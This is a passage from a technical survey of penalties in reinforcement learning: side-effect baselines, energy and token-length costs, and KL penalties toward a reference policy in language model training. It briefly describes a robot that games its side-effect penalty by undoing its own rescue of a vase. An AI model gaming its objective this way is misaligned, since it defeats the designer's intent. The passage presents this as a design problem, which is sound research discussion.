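The penalty also needs a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, examined several baselines in small grids, using a related penalty that measures how many states become harder to reach. The simplest baseline is the starting state. But some changes happen without the program, and a robot penalized for any difference from the starting state may stop a person from eating their lunch.

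Another baseline is the world as it would be by now if the program had never acted. This avoids penalizing the program for changes made by others, but it can lead the program to undo its own good work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Once the robot has its reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

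The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment, as the formula with ∅ does. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back incurs the penalty. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, this baseline avoided both problems. But past damage becomes part of the new baseline. If the robot spills paint, the penalty discourages cleaning it up, because that is a change compared with doing nothing.

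Doing nothing can also cause harm. It is a sensible default for a robot standing in a corridor, but for a car on a motorway it could mean letting go of the steering wheel. The designer then has to choose another default, such as slowing down and staying in lane, which requires knowing in advance what safe behaviour looks like in that situation.

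## Resource costs: energy, information and length of reasoning

A resource cost is a penalty in the objective for using something such as electricity, sensor readings or computing time. Unlike a safety limit, it doesn't rule out any behaviour. The best policy uses more of the resource only where the extra reward exceeds the extra penalty.

### Energy and wear in a walking robot

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg to move at a set speed. Apart from small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward at each step was

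r = −20 × |speed − target speed| − 0.04 × power + survival bonus

The robot cannot measure its energy use directly, so power is estimated as the sum of torque times joint velocity over the 12 motors.

The two weights determine how much energy the robot can use per metre before standing still scores better. A robot that stands still uses almost no power but loses 20 points for every metre per second of missing speed. One that moves at the target speed loses only 0.04 times its power. Moving therefore scores better as long as it takes less than 20/0.04 = 500 joules per metre. The finished gaits used far less, so the penalty affected how the robot moved without making it better to stand still. Early in training, however, the robot learned to stand still, and it began to walk only later.

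The table compares the energy needed to move one metre in simulation with the energy used by a conventional controller, which follows a preset pattern of footfalls.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The reward does not describe any gait, and its weights were the same at all three speeds. The gaits differ because each is efficient only within a certain range of speeds. The learned policy used 65% less energy than the conventional controller at the lowest speed but only 3% less at the highest. The conventional controller is also an easy baseline, since it was not designed to save energy.

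Policies trained without the energy penalty tapped their feet at high frequency, which can burn out a real robot's motors, so the penalty also reduced wear. It does not account for all wear, and Fu and colleagues suggest extra penalties for hard impacts on rough ground. The energy penalty alone was also not enough to produce a good gait. All 10 runs ended in unstable gaits when the robot was trained on perfectly flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground.

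### The cost of reacting to the state

A policy also uses information. To react to an obstacle, a robot has to read a sensor, process the result and perhaps send it over a radio link. The *mutual information* between state and action measures how much the policy's choices depend on the state:

I(S; A) = Σₛ ρ(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ p ), where p(a) = Σₛ ρ(s) π(a|s)

Here ρ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, and p(a) is how often it takes action a overall. The mutual information is zero when the policy uses the same action probabilities in every state.

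*Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (2018) describes two extremes. With no information about the state, the policy must make the same choice in every state, and with complete information it can take the best action in each one. A limit on mutual information allows a smooth range of policies in between.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can keep left or right. In 80% of places the right side is blocked, so left is worth 1.0 and right 0. In 10% both sides are clear and right is slightly better, at 1.0 against 0.9. In the remaining 10% the left side is blocked, so left is worth 0 and right 1.0. With a weight τ on the mutual information, the best policy is

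π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

With τ = 0.2, the robot keeps right 95% of the time where the left side is blocked, but only 17% of the time where right is slightly better. With an entropy bonus of the same weight, these figures are 99% and 62%. The information cost makes the policy follow its usual choice when the two sides are nearly equal in value and depart from it when the other side is much better.

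This formula resembles the one for a KL penalty with a fixed reference. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls that penalty the information cost. But mutual information and the KL penalty can differ. A robot that always keeps left uses no information about the state, so its mutual information is zero, but its KL divergence from a coin toss is 0.69. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) similarly notes that a KL penalty discourages complex policies but does not directly address the rate at which information passes from the environment to the actions.

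Because p is an average over all states, the penalty in one state depends on what the policy does in the others. Mutual information is therefore a function of the whole occupancy measure, and no regularizer h applied to each state separately can reproduce it.

Whether the information cost should stay in the objective depends on the application. *Guided Policy Exploration* and *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) use the information limit to control exploration, so it serves as a training aid. For a robot that sends camera images over a metered link, the amount of information used approximates a running cost.

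### A price for each token

A language model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, and each one takes time and money. The simplest remedy is a linear penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward for a correct answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each token incurs a fixed penalty, and the model can reason for either 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. On an easy problem, the model is correct 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 90% with 4,000. The extra 3,000 tokens add 0.10 to the expected reward, so they are worthwhile only if the penalty per token is below 0.10/3,000, or about 0.000033. On a hard problem, the model is correct 10% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 60% with 4,000, so the extra tokens are worthwhile up to a penalty of 0.50/3,000, or about 0.00017. The table gives the expected reward after subtracting the token penalty.

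| Price per token | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best policy gives a short answer to the easy problem and reasons at length on the hard one, although neither is labelled as easy or hard. At 0.0002, it also gives the short answer to the hard problem, and accuracy there falls from 60% to 10% because the penalty has removed reasoning that the problem needed.

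The best answer length depends on how much the extra tokens raise accuracy, which is not the same as how difficult the problem is. If a long answer raises accuracy on a nearly hopeless problem only from 1% to 3%, it stops being worthwhile once the penalty reaches 0.000007 per token. A penalty of 0.0001 per token therefore leads to short answers on both the easiest and the hardest problems.

The AI company DeepSeek (2026) trained its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a price that users can change. The prompt includes an effort level b between 1 and 100, and training subtracts

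min( C, k(b) × tokens / L )

from the reward, where L is a reference length, C is the largest possible deduction and the coefficient k(b) falls exponentially as b rises. The model writes several answers to each problem at each effort level, and the algorithm compares only answers written at the same level.

DeepSeek explains the exponential schedule by applying the example's reasoning to one token at a time. At the preferred length, one more token raises the chance of solving the problem by exactly the penalty for that token. Suppose this gain halves with every 2,000 tokens. Halving the penalty then lengthens the preferred answer by 2,000 tokens. An exponential schedule divides the penalty by the same factor at each equal step in effort, so each step adds the same number of tokens. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, partly because the effort instruction can itself change how the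 model reasons.

At effort 25, the model used an average of 4,600 tokens on the AIME 2026 competition and 29,100 on MathArena Apex, a much harder set of mathematics problems. The same token penalty produced very different lengths, as in the example. At effort 100, the averages were 11,400 and 86,100. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. These figures compare settings of one penalized model, so they do not show how well it would have done without a penalty.

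Once an answer is long enough to incur the maximum deduction C, further tokens don't increase the penalty, so it no longer provides an incentive to stop.

### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user state a length instead of an effort level. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem and trained the model on

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − tokens|

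This formula also penalizes answers that are shorter than the target. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer to the easy problem above loses 0.9, so the model should give the longer answer even though it adds only 10 points of accuracy. With a target of 1,000, it should give the short answer even to the hard problem. The target determines the length in every case because the weight of 0.0003 is higher than both per-token penalties at which the best length changes in the example.

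A second version treats the number as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip( α × (maximum − tokens) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

The function clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With α again at 0.0003, the reward for a correct answer is 0.5 at exactly the maximum length, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens below it, and 1 at 1,667 or more below. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the expected reward on the easy problem is 0.80 for the short answer and 0.45 for the long one, and on the hard problem it is 0.10 and 0.30. This version therefore adapts the length to the problem, much as a penalty on length does.

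Aggarwal and Welleck tested both versions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with length targets of up to 4,000 tokens. On mathematics, the exact version was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained with the same context size but no length control. The maximum version matched the uncontrolled model, and sometimes did better than the exact version while using half the tokens. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit. That method often stops the model in the middle of a step, whereas a model trained to work within a limit can plan for it.

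The average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. Long and short answers cancel out in these averages, however. The typical (root-mean-square) error on mathematics was about 18%, so users who need a firm limit on every answer still have to enforce it. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with the same two formulas and limits of up to 16,384 tokens, first on the exact version for about 300 steps and then on the maximum version for about 100.

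### Discounting reasoning tokens

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use the ordinary discount factor γ to shorten answers. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, and a correct answer after K reasoning tokens earns γᴷ instead of 1. Each token therefore reduces the reward for a correct answer by a fraction of about 1 − γ.

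They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best of a finite set of policies has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. The discount then removes only tokens that do not improve accuracy. How close γ has to be depends on the problem. In the example, the easy problem keeps its 90% accuracy only if 1 − γ is below about 0.00004, and in that range the discount does not shorten the answers, because the extra tokens improve accuracy.

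Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, which holds when both are very small. At higher values they differ, because the penalty also applies to wrong answers. On the hard problem, discounting favours the long answer until 1 − γ reaches about 0.0006. Without discounting, the switch to the short answer occurs at a per-token penalty less than a third as large. Discounting therefore preserves reasoning that the problem needs, but it also preserves wasteful reasoning. On the nearly hopeless problem, a discount of 0.0001 per token still favours the long answer, which uses 3,000 extra tokens to gain two points of accuracy.

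A discount rewards short answers so strongly that the model can collapse, learning to stop early and losing the ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues slowed the model's change during training with a KL penalty to a reference policy, which they regularly replaced with a copy of the current model. They also discounted only the reasoning, not the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

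The table shows some of their results, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Benchmark | Mean tokens, without → with discount | Accuracy (%), without → with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 218 → 170 | 91.06 → 91.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 491 → 385 | 64.80 → 64.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 328 → 258 | 24.48 → 24.75 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 1,264 → 800 | 14.00 → 19.33 |
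| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 1,060 → 708 | 36.91 → 35.67 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the discount saved between 13% and 43% of the tokens, and the largest drop in accuracy was 1.24 points. The losses are so small partly because Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ and reported the one with the shortest answers among those that did not lower accuracy in training. A stronger discount reduced accuracy in a separate test. The answers were only hundreds of tokens long, while DeepSeek's model writes tens of thousands on hard problems, so the savings may not carry over to answers that long.

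### Penalties that remove needed steps

A penalty on total length does not distinguish a useful check from a repeated one. In common training methods, every token in an answer receives the same signal. If a correct answer contains one essential check and 2,000 redundant tokens, a length penalty lowers the signal for every token, including those in the check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes this problem and a method called DeCS, which identifies the shortest stretch of reasoning that leads to the correct answer and penalizes only the tokens after that stretch.

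*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured the accuracy lost to length penalties. A penalty on the whole answer shortened the reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 3.9%. A fixed penalty for each step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, where solutions need many steps. Dividing one total penalty evenly among the steps worked better, with an average accuracy of 53.4% at 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which varies the penalty between steps, achieved the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) also varies the penalty, according to the role of each part of the reasoning.

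Other methods vary the penalty between problems. The adaptive length penalty, also covered in the *Reward Modeling* survey, estimates difficulty from how often the model solves a problem in several attempts, and penalizes each token more on easy problems than on hard ones. This helps protect long solutions, but it also penalizes tokens only lightly on problems the model almost never solves. *APR* (2026) argues that such methods still penalize the answer as a whole and may remove necessary steps.

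*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes passages where the model reconsiders its own work, after finding that wrong answers contain too many of them. That finding alone does not show that reconsidering causes errors, since hard problems could lead to both. The paper also found that the model reconsiders more on complex problems, so its penalty adapts to the problem's complexity.

*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding model, gradually penalizes successful runs that exceed an allowance of N tokens. A successful run earns 1 if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α log(n/N) if it uses a larger number n. With α = 0.1, each doubling beyond the allowance lowers the reward by about 0.07, so the penalty for each additional token shrinks as the run gets longer. Failed runs receive no length penalty, which avoids discouraging exploration on tasks the model cannot yet solve.

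### Prices, budgets and the goal

A designer can set a penalty for each unit of a resource or limit the amount available. Suppose half the problems are like the easy one above and half like the hard one. A penalty of 0.0001 per token leads to an average of 2,500 tokens per answer and an accuracy of 70%. A limit of 2,500 tokens on every answer rules out all the long answers, and accuracy falls to 45%. An average budget of 2,500 tokens per answer, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier, allows the same choices as the penalty and achieves the same 70% accuracy.

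A fixed length penalty and an average budget give different results when the mix of problems changes. If 90% of the problems are hard, the average length rises to 3,700 tokens under the fixed penalty, and accuracy is 62%. The budget keeps the average at 2,500 tokens, so only half of all problems can get a long answer, and accuracy is 42%. The penalty therefore suits an operator who can buy more computing time when it is useful, while the budget suits a robot with a fixed battery or a service with a fixed number of processors. If every answer has to meet a deadline, a limit on each answer is necessary.

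A cost is part of the goal when somebody actually bears it, as with the delivery robot's electricity. The price should then depend on what the resource costs and what the result is worth. If a million tokens cost $10 and a user values a correct answer at 10 cents, each token costs 0.0001 of a correct answer, and the short answer is better on the easy problem. If another user values a correct answer at $10, each token costs only 0.000001 of a correct answer, and the long answer is better on both problems. No single price suits both users, which is a reason to let them choose the effort level, as DeepSeek does.

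By this standard, an adaptive penalty that penalizes tokens more on easy problems does not reflect real resource use, since a token takes the same computing time on easy and hard problems. It can still help training if it prevents damage to the model's reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues instead put accuracy first and use length only to choose between equally accurate policies. This makes sense for a developer who does not know what users would pay for a correct answer, but it will accept 3,000 extra tokens for even a tiny gain in accuracy.

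The designer also has to decide which resource to count. DeepSeek trained a version of its model in which several copies work on a task together, and penalized the estimated time until the whole task is finished. This encourages dividing the work among copies. A penalty on tokens would discourage it, because two copies working in parallel use more tokens than one, even though they may finish sooner.

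Even when a penalty is part of the goal, applying it from the start of training may do harm. With such a penalty, the walking robot first learned to stand still, and a language model penalized for every token may stop trying long solutions before it learns to make them work. Ayoub and colleagues suggest letting the model discover strategies with long reasoning first and shortening them afterwards. The penalty would then be added late and kept in the objective, the reverse of the usual schedule for an entropy bonus.

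## Penalties for leaving a reference policy in language model training

The most common penalty in language model training lowers the reward as the model moves away from a *reference policy*, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning.

The frozen copy has useful properties that the reward doesn't measure. A program that checks only the final number of a mathematics solution gives the same reward to a readable solution and to one that switches between languages. The copy makes readable text likely because it learned from human writing. It also gives harmful answers a low probability if its developers had already trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and it spreads its probability over several ways of solving a problem. The penalty slows the loss of these properties, but it also slows the correction of the copy's common mistakes.

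*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces the penalty for leaving a reference policy to control theory. Jaques and colleagues first applied it to sequence models in 2017, so that the model would keep what it had learned from data before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues applied it in 2019 to language models trained on human preferences, where it also limits how far a model can exploit errors in a learned reward.

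### A penalty on every token

For a prompt x, training maximizes

E[ R(y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where y is a whole answer drawn from the policy π, R(y) is its reward and π_ref is the reference. Computing this divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so the training program estimates it from the answers it samples.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio for the answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 under the policy and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 under the reference. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, which add up to 0.47. With β = 0.1, the program deducts 0.047 from the reward. The third token lowers the deduction because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does. The sum for a single answer can even be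 negative, although the average over many answers has to be positive.

### The best policy under the penalty

Treating each whole answer as one action gives the same kind of optimum as the KL penalty in the earlier table of regularizers, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. The table shows the final probability of the rewarded answer.

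| Reference probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the policy that gives the answer 96% of the time has a KL divergence of 6.4 from the reference. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.64, which leaves a net gain of about 0.31. At β = 0.5 the penalty for the same policy would be 3.2, more than three times the reward it could receive, so the optimum stays close to the reference.

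The last row stays at zero for every β, as it does for any action the reference excludes. Language models normally give every text some positive probability, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect as zero. At β = 0.1, an answer whose reference probability is 10⁻³⁰ rises to about 10⁻²⁶, and the program will not sample it in any realistic amount of training. *SAGE* (2026) describes the result as stable training with exploration limited to what the reference already covers.

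Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. If the reference uses one correct method ten times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, at every positive β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a reference with full support prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few answers. This protection weakens when rewards differ. With β = 0.01, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1.0 grows by a factor of 22,000 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0.9. The second answer keeps a positive probability but may never be sampled again.

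Solving the formula for the reward gives β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this to train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the code, which widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap is 1.39, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.14 at β = 0.1.

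### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty discussed so far is *reverse KL*, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over answers sampled from the policy, while *forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over answers sampled from the reference.

Suppose the reference uses four strategies equally often, and the policy uses one of them 97% of the time and the other three 1% each. Reverse KL is 1.22 and forward KL is 2.08. If the policy then cuts each of those three to one in a million, reverse KL rises only to 1.39, while forward KL rises to 8.98. Reverse KL therefore does little to stop a policy from abandoning strategies it already rarely uses.

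Forward KL has the opposite weakness. Suppose the policy writes nonsense 10% of the time, the reference writes it once in a million, and the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities for all other text. Reverse KL is then 1.06, but forward KL is 0.11. If the reference never wrote the nonsense, reverse KL would be infinite, but forward KL would still be 0.11.

People often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", which suggests that switching direction would preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes forward KL for this purpose, along with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both policies with their average and never exceeds 0.69. But the direction matters less than the size of β relative to the differences in reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward penalty the strategies other than the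 best one receive a total share of at most

β (1 − reference share of the best strategy) / Δ

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best reward and any other. With four equally likely strategies, a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.01, that share is at most 1.5%. Under reverse KL it would be about 10⁻²². Forward KL preserves far more, but a user who samples a few answers would see one strategy in either case.

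More varied outputs may also be less accurate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful. The result comes from one small model, so it doesn't settle which direction of KL works better for other tasks.

### Correct estimates with incorrect gradients

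Programs commonly estimate reverse KL in one of two ways. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, the estimators are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Both estimators average to the reverse KL over tokens drawn from the policy. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

Training requires the gradient of the penalty, however, and a correct estimate of the penalty may not give a correct gradient. The average penalty is the sum, over tokens, of each token's probability times its estimated penalty, and both factors change when the model changes. Deducting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in the probabilities, while adding it to the *loss*, the function that the software differentiates, accounts only for the change in the estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found the second practice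 in several open-source projects and papers and showed that it generally gives the wrong gradient. The paper also found code that left out a token's effect on the penalties for later tokens.

The table shows how large the errors can be for a policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, when the reference gives each token 50%. It lists the average gradient with respect to the first token's logit. The correct value is 0.222, and a positive value moves the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives the results that Shah and colleagues report for training on mathematics.

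| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | no penalty, only noise | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | moves away from the reference | collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | gradient of forward KL | stable |

Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, −0.078, because K3 is 0.10 for the token that the policy overuses and 0.58 for the one it underuses. Deducting these amounts discourages the underused token more than the overused one. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss gives −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222, which is the correct gradient.

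GRPO, the common algorithm described earlier, uses K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of K3 is that of forward KL for each next token, with the preceding text drawn from the policy. Some results reported for a "reverse KL penalty" therefore come from training with something closer to a forward one.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the loss should have matched training with no penalty, but its noise made Llama unstable at all values except 0.1. The other two versions were stable, and K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were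 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

The reason for this advantage is unclear. Models trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy, and those trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, but Shah and colleagues say that neither fact explains the scores. Even with the correct gradient, scores fell as the penalty coefficient β rose. On a task of predicting what code does, the model trained without a penalty outperformed those trained with β = 0.1.

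The penalty was more useful in *asynchronous* training, which saves time by training on answers that an older version of the model wrote. With answers up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old and β = 0.005, training on an arithmetic game was unstable without a penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. None of the four versions has the correct gradient in this setting, because the samples come from an older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) corrects for this by weighting each answer by w, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For long answers, w is a product of many ratios and can vary so much that the corrected gradient may be too noisy to use.

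### Dropping the penalty when a program can check the answer

When the reward is learned from people's judgements, the penalty guards against errors in that reward. A program that checks mathematical answers makes far fewer errors, so several developers have asked whether the penalty is still useful when such a program supplies the reward.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the penalty. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Removing the reference also saves memory. Training raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to 50% on the AIME 2024 competition. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%, and DeepSeek's earlier model of the same size had reached 47% with twice as many updates. To account for the rise from 30% to 50%, the paper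 adds five other changes to GRPO one at a time. Removing the penalty is not one of them, so the result shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. *UloRL* later followed DAPO in leaving it out.

ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) keeps the penalty but changes the reference policy during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated with recent methods), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred updates because the divergence from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. A rough calculation shows that this can happen even with a small β. If the average log-ratio is 0.05 per token and the program sums the penalty over the whole answer, a 10,000-token answer has a total log-ratio of 500. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer.

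ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and resets the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past gradients. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did the same when a long run suddenly lost accuracy on Codeforces programming problems, and in other runs when progress stopped and the divergence jumped.

If the developer repeatedly makes the trained policy the new reference, the original model eventually limits only the speed of change, much like the penalty on each step in policy mirror descent. For example, with β = 0.5, training to the optimum raises the probability of the answer with reference probability 0.001 to 0.007. Resetting the reference and training again raises it to 0.05, and three more rounds raise it to 0.29, 0.75 and 0.96. These five rounds produce exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.1 with the original reference.

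Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a penalty can prevent a decline late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score peaked. The training reward then kept rising while the score fell, although the checking program was the same. They restarted from the peak, with that model as the reference, and tried four penalty coefficients. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0, it prevented both the decline and any improvement. Performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original base model as the reference instead.

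Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the KL penalty. As β rose, reverse KL fell sharply but forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests that the model was losing some of the reference policy's solutions. But their main runs used the K3 estimator in the loss, which already follows a forward KL gradient at each token, according to Shah and colleagues' analysis. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with another estimator, half the squared log-ratio, whose gradient they describe as unbiased. The failure therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of estimator, and the direction of KL may be only part of the explanation.

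Huang and colleagues' own method removes the penalty but keeps the reference. It adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of answers in training, and optimizes a weighted mixture of the policy and the reference. After 200 more updates, the 7B model's score rose from 37.1% to 43.0% on AIME 2024 and from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025. An 8B model improved from 37.0% to 48.1% on AIME 2024 and from 28.1% to 34.5% on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 figures are the fairer test, because Huang and colleagues used the 2024 scores to choose which version of each model to report. Here too, resetting the reference every 80 to 160 updates gave higher scores than keeping it fixed.

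### Collapse onto the likeliest valid strategy

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep at least a small penalty. In its model, the policy first picks a strategy and then writes an answer with it. Suppose the base model picks one valid strategy 30% of the time, another valid one 10% of the time and an invalid one 60% of the time, and both valid strategies always lead to a correct answer. If training converges with a tiny positive penalty coefficient β, the invalid strategy disappears and the valid ones keep their 3:1 ratio, at 75% and 25%. Without any penalty, the policy ends up using only the strategy that started at 30%.

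The difference comes from the self-reinforcing effect of the policy gradient, which favours the more common of two equally good strategies as long as the policy still makes mistakes. The reward does not restore the other strategy. A KL penalty does, because it penalises the first strategy more heavily as its share rises above its share in the reference policy.

This result assumes exact gradients, training to convergence, and strategies that succeed equally often. A tiny β restores the balance so slowly that real runs may stop before it has any effect. If one strategy succeeds slightly more often, a small β still lets it take over. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only opposes, and only if the developer tunes it carefully.

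The main experiments of Cheng and colleagues compare models before and after training, so they do not test the effect of the penalty. They do show that training usually narrows a model's range of answers only partly. After 200 updates on mathematics, Qwen3-14B averaged 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 in the same number of answers. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. On many mathematics benchmarks, the trained model was more accurate than the base model with one attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

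### Differences behind the disagreement

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the starting points and the measures of success differ. *DAPO* began with a model that could solve almost none of the test problems, so it had much room to improve and little skill on that test to lose. Huang and colleagues began with a model already at its peak, where further training was more likely to damage existing skills. *DAPO* also measured accuracy averaged over single answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues examine which valid strategies survive, and losing some of those strategies may not lower single-answer accuracy.

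The studies also differ in their reference policy. *DAPO* and ProRL both describe how a fixed copy of a weak base model holds back a policy that needs to change a lot. *DAPO* removes the copy, while ProRL updates it. ARMOR's results support updating it, but they also suggest that an ordinary penalty may not be enough even with a good reference. Shah and colleagues found that the age of the training data matters too, since the same kind of penalty that stabilized asynchronous training lowered scores on the code task.

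If mathematical skill is the only goal, the penalty is just a training aid, and a developer can judge it by the final scores. But refusing dangerous requests is also part of the goal, and neither an AIME score nor a program that checks final answers would reveal whether the model had become less likely to refuse. Moving the reference gives little lasting protection against this, because each new reference is a copy of the model with any such loss already in it. The regularizers of Zhan and colleagues can differ from state to state, so a developer could in principle keep a fixed reference and a large β for dangerous requests while moving the reference, or dropping the penalty, for mathematics.

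## How far the regularized optimum lies from the unregularized one

If a regularizer is only a training aid, any reward that the finished policy gives up because of it is a loss. The regularization error is the size of that loss when training finds the regularized optimum exactly. Inexact training adds a separate error. For example, the convergence guarantee of Zhan and colleagues bounds the distance to the optimal regularized Q-values, so an algorithm could reach those values exactly and still have a large regularization error.

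### Lost reward and the shift in value

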